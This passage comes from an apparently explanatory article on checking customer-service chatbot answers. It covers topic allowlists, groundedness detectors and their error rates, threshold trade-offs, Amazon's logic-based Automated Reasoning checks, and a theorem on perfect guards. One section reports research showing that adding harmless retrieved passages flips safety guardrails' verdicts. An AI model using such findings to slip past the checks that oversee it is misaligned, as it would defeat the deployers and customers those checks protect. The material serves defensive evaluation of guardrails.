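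A language model creates the first allowlist by reading the agent's code, instructions, tools and product requirements and inferring what the agent is for. The system then runs in shadow mode, classifying real messages without blocking any, and Uber adds legitimate requests the list missed. Later changes go through tests on examples not used to make them, approval by a person, another period in shadow mode and a limited rollout. If a new version performs badly, the old one stays in use or is restored.

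The researchers wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within 0.1 seconds, which models running on other companies' servers could not do consistently. So they chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters that uses only about three billion of them at a time. In load tests on a single processor, 90% of checks finished within about 0.06 seconds, not counting network delays.

To measure accuracy, the researchers built a set of test messages for four imaginary agents, which handled office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. Half of the 2,000 messages in the main comparison were legitimate. The rest were either attacks, such as attempts to access another person's data, or harmless messages outside the agent's job. The hardest of these were sensible requests meant for another agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

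| What the classifier received | Attacks blocked | Off-topic messages blocked | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Revised allowlist | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist did badly on off-topic messages because it mainly described attacks, and nobody can list every subject that a banking agent should avoid. A list of the tasks it should handle is much shorter. The researchers had revised the allowlist after studying its mistakes on the same messages, which could have exaggerated the improvement. When they repeated the process and tested each revision on messages they had not used to make it, accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%.

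Pal and colleagues conclude that adding a blocklist to the allowlist is not useful, but whether it is depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Adding the blocklist reduced the number of messages the classifier wrongly allowed from 47 to 20, but increased the number it wrongly blocked from 36 to 82. On a test where half the messages are bad, the blocklist is worthwhile if wrongly allowing a message does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one (46 errors added for 27 prevented).

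Real customers send far fewer bad messages. Suppose 100 of the imaginary shop's 10,000 daily answers are off-topic and the shop checks each answer once. At the revised allowlist's error rates, the classifier would block about 94 of those 100, but also about 356 legitimate answers, so nearly four in five blocked answers would be legitimate. Uber reports lower error rates in actual use, with less than 1% of legitimate messages blocked and less than 2% of bad ones allowed. At those limits, the shop would block 98 off-topic answers and 99 legitimate ones. Uber's system also rejects messages too long for the classifier, which make up about 2.1% of its traffic. The reported rate of wrong blocks presumably excludes these messages, since it is lower than 2.1%.

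The classifier blocked 92% of test messages that combined a legitimate request with an off-topic or malicious one. Blocking the whole message is sensible when a booking request hides an attack, but a customer who asks about a coat and adds a harmless question about the weather may get no help with the coat. A deployer could reduce this problem by asking the customer to send the questions separately.

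Restricting a chatbot to certain subjects does not check whether its answers are true. Clinic chatbots routinely handle questions about doctors' qualifications, so an ordinary allowlist would let through both the question to Aesthetify's chatbot and the false answer. To prevent this, the clinic would have to remove qualifications from the permitted subjects and send customers who ask about them to a fixed page or an employee. It could also set the classifier to block any answer stating or implying that a doctor is a specialist. This would catch many of the synonyms that a keyword filter misses, but it would still block true statements about real specialists unless the classifier had access to each doctor's actual qualifications.

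The imaginary shop can use the same approach for medical or legal advice, which it has no reason to give. But excluding returns would take away much of the chatbot's value. To stop the wrong answer about the coat while allowing correct answers about returns, the shop needs a check that compares the chatbot's answers with the returns policy.

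## Software that compares an answer with its source documents

A groundedness check tests whether the source documents support each claim in an answer. It would have suited Aesthetify better than a keyword filter, because it could have flagged the false answers about the two directors and let through true statements about doctors who were specialists.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose the imaginary shop's chatbot drafts this reply about the coat from the sale: "Yes, you can still return it. Customers have 30 days, and return postage is free." Software first splits the draft into claims, which are statements that can each be true or false on their own. This draft has three: the customer can still return the coat, customers have 30 days, and return postage is free.

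Fixed grammatical rules or a language model can split the answer into claims. Either way, the software has to replace "it" with "the coat bought in the sale three weeks ago" so that the first claim can be checked on its own. Those details appear only in the customer's question, so the software has to use the conversation as well as the documents. In *HalluDetect* (2025), which tested legal chatbots, a detector flagged an email as unsupported even though the user had supplied it earlier in the chat.

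The software then pairs each claim with passages from the documents. It can reuse the passages the chatbot retrieved, or search again with the claim as the query, which takes longer but may find a page the first search missed. Reading only the closest passage is risky because the claim about 30 days matches the shop's general returns page almost word for word, while the 14-day limit for reduced items is on another page. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring each claim against the full source text.

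Scoring has to measure support, which is different from similarity. "Customers have 30 days" and "customers have 14 days" are very similar sentences. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a check based on similarity caught only 52% of the hallucinations in AI agents' answers. It also had a false-alarm rate of 18%, partly because correct paraphrases often looked too different from the source. Mulakkayala and colleagues instead ask a language model whether the source supports the claim, and calculate

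support score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities that the model gives to each word as its reply. If these are 0.06 and 0.54, the score is 0.1. A higher score means stronger support, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the claim has a 90% chance of being true.

Next, the software combines the scores. *GSAR* (2026) describes two common tools. RAGAS calculates the fraction of claims that the documents support, while HHEM gives a single verdict on the whole answer. A fraction is a poor measure for customer service, because an answer with nine correct claims and one wrong refund period scores 90%. Judging the answer by its worst claim solves this problem but produces more false alarms. A check that wrongly flags 1% of correct claims will flag about 5% of correct five-claim answers. False alarms also add up when a deployer combines several checks. In *Agentic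 Commerce Bench* (2026), seven fraud detectors, each set to a 10% false-alarm rate, would together have sent 47% of cases to review.

Finally, the software compares the combined score with a threshold. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check of this kind sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The deployer chooses a minimum score between 0 and 0.99, and the software either blocks answers below it or only reports them. For conversations, AWS suggests starting at 0.7 with the Standard version. The default is the Classic version, which lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. AWS says Classic does not support conversational use, so a chatbot deployer needs to change the default. Both versions accept at most 1,000 characters for the customer's query, which is too short for a long conversation.

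### Trained detectors and general-purpose judges

The scoring model can be a small detector trained on labelled examples or a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge. Most comparisons use RAGTruth, a collection of almost 18,000 answers in which people marked every unsupported passage. The 2,700 answers in its test set are replies to questions, summaries of news articles and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. They come from models released in 2023, and 35% contain at least one error. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists RAGTruth's error types as evident or subtle contradictions of the source and evident or subtle additions that the source doesn't support.

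The small detector in *LettuceDetect* (2025) caught 78% of the wrong answers in this test set, and its published precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained a detector about 30 times as large and got almost the same result. It caught 740 of 943 wrong answers and flagged 176 of 1,757 correct ones. These figures come from the best of five training runs, one of which produced an unusable detector.

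*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained models on the same collection. Each percentage below is the chance that a check scores a randomly chosen wrong answer worse than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Check | Replies to questions | News summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier (ModernBERT), trained | 80.2% | 62.2% | 79.6% |
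| Qwen3-4B as judge, untrained | 76.1% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge, untrained | 88.8% | 82.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, trained | 93.5% | 91.8% | 93.4% |

Training turned a small open model from one of the weakest judges into the best. Part of this advantage probably comes from learning the habits of RAGTruth's annotators, and it may not carry over to answers about a shop's returns policy. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) tested four ready-made checkers on answers containing computer code, half of which had errors. Only 50 to 53% of the checkers' flags were right, barely more than if they had flagged answers at random. A small model that the researchers had trained partly on code did much better. A deployer therefore needs labelled examples of its own chatbot's answers, at least to test the check and preferably to train it.

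Larger models do not always judge claims more accurately. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge with 9 billion parameters was right about 186 of 300 claims, while one from the same family with 27 billion was right about 156. The larger model answered "not enough information" much more often, and correctly labelled only 44 of the 105 claims that the evidence supported, compared with 72 for the smaller one. In a chatbot, this tendency would produce false alarms about answers that the sources support.

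Splitting the answer into claims can also make a cheaper model accurate enough. *PremiseCheck* (2026) used a language model to split comments in scientific peer reviews into premises, which an inexpensive model then scored. This matched the accuracy of GPT-5.5 judging whole comments, at about half the cost. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) compared methods on answers containing increasing numbers of deliberate errors. Scoring each sentence separately with a small specialised model tracked the errors more reliably than using a judge that gave the whole answer one score.

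Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report in *Grounding Probes* that LettuceDetect takes 0.05 to 0.08 seconds per answer on a data-centre processor, while their own method takes 0.06 to 0.2 seconds. In their method, a language model reads the documents and the answer, and a simple classifier then scores the answer from the model's internal activity. With the smallest model, this scored a wrong answer worse than a right one 88% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers prompted the model to judge the answer. They tried only one prompt, so the gap may be smaller with a better one.

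Checking long documents takes much longer. In *InFi-Check* (2026), trained checkers took 34 to 38 seconds to check long claims against long documents, while commercial frontier models took about 50 seconds and cost three to six times as much.

The computing needed to check a shop's short answers is cheap. The scoring model in PremiseCheck costs 4.2 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If each of the imaginary shop's 10,000 daily answers contains five claims, and scoring each claim means reading 3,000 tokens, the scoring costs about $6 a day. Splitting the answers into claims adds to this cost and takes a more expensive model.

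### Tests on financial chatbots

News summaries are quite different from customer service. The test set in *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), built from Korean financial documents, is a closer match. It has 808 chatbot conversations, half of which contain one inserted error. Some errors change a number or misuse a financial term. In others, the chatbot invents a detail, answers a different question, answers without evidence or refuses to answer when it has evidence. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

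| Judge | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 88% |

Llama had the highest detection rate only because it flagged nearly everything. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably do better.

The commercial judges often flagged a response as an error when it correctly stated that the documents did not contain the answer. A deployer can avoid many of these false alarms by giving the chatbot a standard refusal message and exempting that message from the check, but it then needs another way to find unnecessary refusals.

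Training helped here too. Cho and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 2,624 conversations made in a similar way from other institutions' documents. When sorting answers into four categories, the trained model recognised 97% of the faithful answers and 86% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 97% and 81% for GPT-5.

The researchers also report a field test of a real financial chatbot, in which experts assessed 2,265 answers. They estimate that about 22% contained hallucinations, 11 times the imaginary shop's error rate. Of the 224 hallucinations confirmed by close inspection, 37% added details or opinions that the documents did not support. Another 29% answered questions that the retrieved documents could not answer. Only 20% contradicted the text, so software that looked only for contradictions would have missed most of the hallucinations.

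### Documents that change a check's verdict

Extra text can also sway a model that checks answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied five guardrails, a term that covers many kinds of checks around a model. These five checked for harmful content such as violence, not for truth. The researchers added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests, as a retrieval system would, and looked for changes in the guardrails' verdicts.

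On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of the requests and 8.4% of the answers. A correct verdict became wrong in 72% of the changes on requests and in 64% of a hand-labelled sample of the changes on answers. A single document was enough to change verdicts, and adding more had little further effect. Giving one model more time to reason reduced the changes by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Instructions to ignore the documents reduced the changes in most cases, but often increased the share of them that were mistakes.

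A deployer can keep documents away from a check for harmful content, as AWS's product does by default, but a groundedness check has to read them. She and her colleagues did not measure how often irrelevant passages affect groundedness checks. A deployer can test this by taking answers the check has already scored, adding an unrelated page to the source documents, such as one on shop opening hours, and running the check again. A correct answer about returns, for example, should still pass.

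### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the imaginary shop's check catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 5% of correct ones, which is slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Korean conversations. Of the 200 wrong answers each day, it catches 160 and misses 40. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 correct answers. Only 160 of the 650 flagged answers, about a quarter, are wrong. The check is still useful, because the error rate among the 9,350 answers that pass falls from 2% to about 0.4%.

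In general, if e is the chatbot's error rate, d the share of wrong answers that the check catches and f the share of correct answers that it flags, then

share of flags that are real errors = d × e / (d × e + f × (1 − e))

On RAGTruth, where 35% of answers are wrong, the same check's flags would be right 90% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even though three in four of the shop's flags would be false. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of software that verifies citations, similarly concludes that checking with a language model is useful mainly where errors are common or people sort through the flags.

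Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the shop's current setting, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 60%, flags 1%) | 120 | 80 | 98 | 55% |
| Middle (catches 80%, flags 5%) | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
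| High (catches 90%, flags 15%) | 180 | 20 | 1,470 | 11% |

Reading one flagged answer costs 50 cents in staff time, based on the earlier refund example. Moving from the low threshold to the middle one creates 432 more flags and catches 40 more errors, at $5.40 per additional error. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one costs $25 per additional error. A wrong answer in the refund example cost customers $10 on average, which would justify the middle threshold but not the high one. A shop could set a higher threshold for questions about expensive furniture and a lower one for questions about gift wrapping.

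Mulakkayala and colleagues measured this trade-off for individual claims. Raising the minimum support score from 0.10 to 0.90 cut the unsupported claims their software missed from 254 to 108, but increased false alarms from 1,098 to 2,217. That is almost eight more false alarms for each additional error caught. All the claims came from answers that a detector had already flagged, so errors were much more common than they would be at the shop.

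Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that a deployment must set its own threshold if its error rate differs from the benchmark's. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that can help with this and works like Uber's shadow mode. Employees can estimate the false-alarm rate by reading a few hundred flagged answers. Misses are harder to measure because they are rare among the answers that pass. A random sample of 500 passed answers would contain about two of the shop's misses, too few for a reliable estimate. It is more efficient to insert known errors into correct answers and count how many the check catches, as long as the inserted errors resemble the chatbot's real ones.

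### Rewriting, blocking and handing over

When the check flags an answer, the deployer's software can rewrite it, replace it with a prepared reply or pass the conversation to an employee.

Mulakkayala and colleagues tested three kinds of automatic repair on 916 flagged answers. One answer said that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. The first method deleted the whole claim, the second replaced it with a sentence from the source, and the third had a language model rewrite it without the date.

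Deletion removed the most unsupported material but kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80% and left more errors. All three judges agreed on this order, although they disagreed widely about how many errors remained. Replacement sometimes produced nonsense. In one restaurant description, the software replaced an unsupported claim about the atmosphere with a complaint about the menu.

The repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers that the detector had flagged by mistake. Some of these edits may have removed errors that human annotators had missed, but others probably damaged good answers. This is especially risky with policies, where a short exception can change the meaning. If the shop's chatbot correctly writes "You have 30 days, or 14 for sale items" and the software deletes the second part, the answer becomes wrong for sale items.

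Generating a new answer is safer if that answer goes through the same check. A deployer can also check before generation whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question. Parchiev and colleagues combined this with a groundedness check in a system that answers questions from records of long conversations. The share of given answers that were correct rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, but the system withheld 35.9% of its answers. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 51 right answers and 13 wrong ones with both checks, compared with 62 and 38 without them.

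If the other 36 customers all have to wait for an employee, the checks may cost more than they save. The shop could instead send them a prepared reply with links to its pages on returns and sales, which takes no staff time and makes no new claim about the coat. The shop could then reserve employees for complaints, large purchases and customers who ask again.

### Checking an answer while it appears

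Many chatbots use streaming, displaying an answer word by word as the model generates it. This makes the wait feel shorter, but the customer may read a false claim before the software can check it.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to check streamed text. In synchronous mode, the software checks each piece of text before displaying it, which causes a delay. In asynchronous mode, it displays the text immediately, checks it in the background, and blocks the rest if it finds a problem. That may be too late for a false statement about returns, because the customer may have already read "Yes, you can still return it".

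When software holds back only small pieces of an answer, it may check a claim before the claim is complete. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default interval of 50 characters between checks for AWS's agents. The first 50 characters of the coat answer are "Yes, you can still return it. Customers have 30 da", which ends in the middle of a claim. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies this missing context as a basic weakness of checks on streamed text.

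*SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences as a compromise. The model continues to generate text while the software checks the previous sentence. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains that if the check is slower than the model, it still delays the start of the answer, and the rest appears at roughly the speed of the check. Both papers deal with harmful content, which often shows within one sentence. Statements about policies are harder to check because a later sentence can change the meaning of an earlier one. For example, "You have 30 days to return goods" is misleading by itself but correct if the next sentence adds the 14-day limit for sale items.

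For most customer-service answers, the simplest solution is not to stream. A small detector adds less than a tenth of a second to a short answer that takes two seconds to generate, and the chat window can show a typing indicator during the wait. A slow judge causes a more noticeable delay, so the shop could stream answers on harmless subjects, such as how to measure a coat size, and hold back only those about prices, refunds or deadlines until the check is complete.

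### False answers that pass the check

A groundedness check compares an answer only with the documents, which may be out of date. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 21 but leaves the old page in the chatbot's document collection, the check will approve "30 days" and may flag "21 days". Outdated reference documents were one of the categories of error in the Korean field test. *Context validation (grounding)*, published by a chatbot vendor, therefore tells customers to remove obsolete material. Connecting the public website and the chatbot to the same copy of each policy is safer still, because an employee then has to change it only once.

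An answer can also pass the check despite leaving out something the customer needs. The general returns page fully supports "The shop gives customers 30 days to return goods", but a customer with a sale coat also needs to know the exception. Checking the claims in an answer cannot reveal a missing one, so the software also has to list the conditions in the documents that apply to the customer's question and test whether the answer mentions each one. Omissions can even improve ordinary scores. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a developer can make a repair system score as well as they like by having it delete more of each answer.

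An answer can also be true but respond to a different question. In one of AWS's examples, a customer asks about the charges for using a checking account, and the chatbot gives the late-payment charge for a credit card. The documents support the figure, but the customer may think it applies to the checking account. AWS's product scores relevance separately to catch such answers. The mistake is difficult to spot when the answer uses closely related information. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 93% of the irrelevant answers in K-FinHallu written by GPT-4o, which tended to be plainly off topic, but only 68% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used nearby information from the same document. Consumer law can treat a true answer as misleading if it responds to the wrong question in this way.

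The coat question also requires a calculation. One page sets a 14-day limit and the customer mentions three weeks, but no passage states that it is too late to return this coat. A language model checking the answer has to combine the two facts, and it can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. For rules about dates and amounts, the shop can instead turn the policy into formal logic and let software work out the result, as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks do.

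## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks and other rule-based validation

Formal logic is the most elaborate kind of rule-based validation. Simpler checks, written in a few lines of ordinary code, catch many errors in prices, dates and order numbers, and they always return the same result for the same input.

### Formats, permitted values and lookups

A format check tests whether a value is written in the right form. If every order number at the imaginary shop has four digits, code can reject a draft that mentions order 11822, but it can't tell whether order 1182 belongs to this customer. A check of permitted values compares the draft with a list. The shop has only two returns periods, 14 and 30 days, so code can reject an answer that offers 60. It would still pass a draft that wrongly offers 30 days for the coat from the sale, because 30 is on the list.

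With a lookup, the model writes a placeholder for the returns period, and software fills in the number from the shop's database just before the answer appears. The software can also use the order record, which shows that the coat was a reduced item bought 21 days ago, to work out that the last day for a return has passed. The model can no longer misquote the number, but it may still choose the wrong placeholder or write "you can still return it" next to a correct date that has already passed. For the riskiest facts, it is safer to let the software write the whole sentence.

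A long policy needs many such rules, and language models can help write them. In *interwhen* (2026), a model turns each policy rule into a small program before the system goes into use. One rule, from a simulated shop, allows refunds for cancelled orders only to the original payment method. Vague rules such as "respond as soon as possible" are much harder to turn into code.

For an ordinary sentence about who qualifies for a refund, something first has to translate the meaning into values that software can compare.

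### From a written policy to a verdict

Automated Reasoning checks are a feature of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for building applications on AI models. The deployer uploads a policy document, and a language model converts it into variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that a variable can be true or false, a number, or one value from a fixed list, and that most rules should be if-then statements. People can then read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them with sample questions and answers.

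When the chatbot drafts an answer, several language models independently translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. Each translation consists of premises (the facts of the customer's situation) and claims (what the answer asserts). By default, all the translations have to agree in meaning.

A solver then tests whether the policy's rules and the premises together imply that the claim is true, imply that it is false, or leave it open. A solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, or proves that there are none.

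| Verdict | Meaning | What AWS advises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P force C to be true | Display the answer |
| Invalid | M and P force C to be false | Rewrite or block the answer |
| Satisfiable | C could be true or false | Add the missing condition, ask the customer, or display the answer with a caveat |
| Impossible | P contradicts the rules or itself | Look for a contradiction in the question, then in the policy |
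| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | Ask the customer, or improve the descriptions of the variables |
| No translations | The variables cannot express some or all of the text | Treat the untranslated text as a warning |

A seventh verdict covers text that is too complex to process.

The "satisfiable" verdict is useful when rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, gives the example of a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. Admission is $37.50, less a 40% discount, plus a $10 fee and 10% tax, which comes to $35.75. A chatbot answers that the visitor can't afford it. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar of admission, and using credit cuts the discount to 25%. The solver found that $15 of credit brings the total to about $35.34, which the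 visitor can afford. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the chatbot's answer.

### Air Canada's fare rule in logic

Take the rule from the Air Canada case that a refund requires an application before travel. With two true-or-false variables, it becomes

refundAllowed → appliedBeforeTravel

The arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". The chatbot had said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days. A correct translation of that part of its answer is

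premises: appliedBeforeTravel = false, daysSinceTicket ≤ 90

claim: refundAllowed = true

The solver checks whether the premise, the claim and the rule can all be true at once. They can't, because the claim sets refundAllowed to true, and the rule then requires appliedBeforeTravel to be true, but the premise sets it to false. Setting refundAllowed to false removes the contradiction, so the verdict is "invalid", and the service returns the rule that the answer broke. The 90 days don't affect the verdict because no rule mentions them.

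Now suppose the chatbot rewrites its answer as "You can get the refund if you apply before you fly." The verdict is only "satisfiable", because the rule states a condition that customers must meet but doesn't guarantee a refund to everyone who meets it. A policy made up only of prohibitions can expose wrong promises, but it can't approve correct ones. To approve the new answer, the solver needs another rule that lists everything sufficient for a refund, such as a death in the immediate family together with an application before travel.

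The check would have stopped Air Canada's error if the airline had included the rule, the models had translated the answer correctly and other software had acted on the findings. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only reports its findings, so the deployer's own software has to withhold the answer.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), has slightly different wording, and neither document describes a test. AWS was still using the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026).

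The closest match in the research paper is a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

Soundness differs from accuracy in the usual sense. A check that approved nothing would score 100%, and at the imaginary shop, where 2% of answers are wrong, a check that approved everything would score 98%. The researchers acknowledge that withholding approval can raise a check's soundness score, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the check approves.

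Their test started from a public collection of questions about 59 documents, with human-written answers. They made wrong answers mechanically by removing a necessary condition, reversing the conclusion or combining contradictory conditions. This gave 377 correct examples and 186 others, 14 of which were questions the documents could not answer. They ran each example three times, for 1,689 decisions. The test used rules that software had derived from the documents and nobody had corrected.

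| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Language models as judges, three verdicts must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| One language model as judge, with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% |

The strictest setting approved only 15% of the correct answers. Only 42.4% of its decisions were right, whereas approving every answer would have been right 67% of the time. An and colleagues defend the strict setting because a wrong approval in finance or health care can do far more harm than a delay. That is a good reason to use it for a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for a loan, but a weaker one for a chatbot that answers questions about coats.

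With one translation, Amazon's solver-based check had no clear advantage over the three judges, since both approved about 12 correct answers for every wrong one. Requiring three translations to agree raised the check's ratio to 17 to one.

At the strictest setting's rates, the imaginary shop's check would approve about four of the 200 wrong answers each day and 1,460 of the 9,800 correct ones. About 0.25% of the approved answers would be wrong, compared with 0.4% for the groundedness check in the earlier example. But the shop would need another way to handle the roughly 8,340 correct answers that weren't approved, compared with 490 under the groundedness check. The comparison is rough because the two sets of rates come from different material.

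Correcting the rules by hand can help considerably. The researchers spent several hours doing this for the airline Ryanair's refund policy. Before the corrections, the check approved 11 of 44 correct answers and two of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The people who revised the rules had already seen about two-thirds of the test cases, and a check that approves 15% of wrong answers would still have a one-in-20 chance of approving none of 18.

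### Rewriting answers with the solver's findings

A deployer can also send the findings back to the chatbot and have it rewrite its answer. An and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the rules. The share of answers judged valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, because the solver supplies one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false, and the model can add the condition that separates them. Rewriting was less effective when the translations disagreed, and it never resolved an "impossible" verdict. Those problems usually require a change to the policy.

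The same check graded the rewritten answers, which may have inflated the result. In a related experiment with up to ten rounds of rewriting, a panel of language-model judges also assessed the final answers and rejected about 43% of those that Amazon's check had approved (calculated from the published figures). The panel rejects many correct answers, so the real share of errors was probably lower. Amazon's check did clearly better on the 14 unanswerable questions. It ended up approving one answer, while the panel approved nine in its own rounds of rewriting and three other methods approved all 14.

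Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so a first check and three more after rewrites would take 20 to 60 seconds, not counting the chatbot's writing time. Few customers will wait that long in a chat window. The service also cannot check a streamed answer piece by piece, and it works only in English. It is better suited to slower work, such as reviewing design proposals at Amazon's logistics business, where, according to AWS, experts make the final decisions.

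No one seems to have evaluated the product independently. Outsiders can't repeat the main test exactly, because Amazon has not released its extended set of questions. The researchers also caution that their mechanically altered answers may not resemble real chatbot mistakes.

### Translation errors and gaps in the rules

The solver's verdict is right if the rules and the translation are right, so errors come from the steps before the solver runs.

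Translation depends heavily on how the deployer describes each variable. In one of AWS's examples, an employee mentions having worked somewhere for two years, but the variable counts months. The models may not convert years to months if the description only says something like "how long the employee has worked", so AWS recommends spelling out the conversion. The shop would have to do the same for "three weeks ago". Requiring several models to agree removes many slips, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make.

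In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Stanford researchers Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tried another way to find such mistakes. A model translates a legal provision into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a formal tool compares the two logical versions. Any difference between them indicates a translation error. If they match, the translation is probably faithful, though a consistent misreading would also produce a match. The researchers tested the method on laws, including the Texas Transportation Code, but not on Amazon's product.

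Missing rules are more dangerous because the check can approve a wrong answer. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim they can hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may come back as valid. Similarly, if the shop uploaded its general returns page but forgot the page on sales, the solver would prove that a customer can return the coat after three weeks. The service does list any text it could not translate, and a careful deployer would not automatically display an answer when that list contains something important.

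Even a complete document can produce faulty rules, especially where one passage makes an exception to another. Ryanair's policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let on board. The software turned both passages into strict rules. When a test answer correctly stated that such a passenger could get a refund, the software judged it "impossible". The same problem would arise with the coat if one rule allowed all returns within 30 days and another forbade returns of sale items after 14. On day 21, the two rules would contradict each other whatever the chatbot answered. To fix this, the shop would have to limit the first rule to items not in the sale.

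Sometimes the policy itself is ambiguous. Ryanair passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes people who waited and flew anyway. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model translating an ambiguous requirement may choose one reading without flagging the ambiguity, and proposes screening for ambiguity first. The simple fare rule above has this problem too. Moffatt applied after flying out but a day before flying home, so whether he applied "before travel" for the second ticket depends on whether "travel" means the whole trip or each flight. Someone at the company has to decide, preferably before a customer asks, and should then rewrite the public policy to match.

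AWS has since automated some of this repair work. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the software can now identify changes that would make a policy pass the deployer's tests. This makes it more important that the tests are correct, because the software will also fit the policy to a test with a wrong expected answer.

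Rules go out of date, as source documents do. A deployer can attach a fixed, numbered version of its policy to the chatbot, which prevents accidental changes but also keeps old rules in force. The saved tests won't reveal the problem because they still expect the old answers, so whoever changes the returns page also has to update the rules and the tests.

### A theorem about perfect guards

Better engineering can reduce these errors, but for some policies no software can eliminate them. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved which policies have this limit.

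In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always either blocks the output or passes it. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given text is forbidden. The theorem is that, for a language model that can produce every finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

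One half of the proof is simple. If an algorithm can decide the policy, the guard runs it and blocks whatever is forbidden.

For the other half, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden. They try every combination of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces that text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every text. They then run the guard on that prompt and text to get the answer. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy has no perfect guard. Any guard for such a policy must make infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could correct a finite number with a list of exceptions and end up with a perfect guard.

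A ban on certain phrases is decidable, since software only has to scan the text for them. A policy that forbids every false statement about whole numbers and permits every true one is undecidable if the statements can involve both addition and multiplication, because Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can list all such true statements. The policy is decidable if the statements can involve addition but not multiplication.

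Refund rules are decidable. Once the coat example has been translated into variables, the solver only has to compare 21 days with 14. The mistakes Amazon's check makes come from errors in the translation or the rules, not from the limits on formal proof that Gödel identified.

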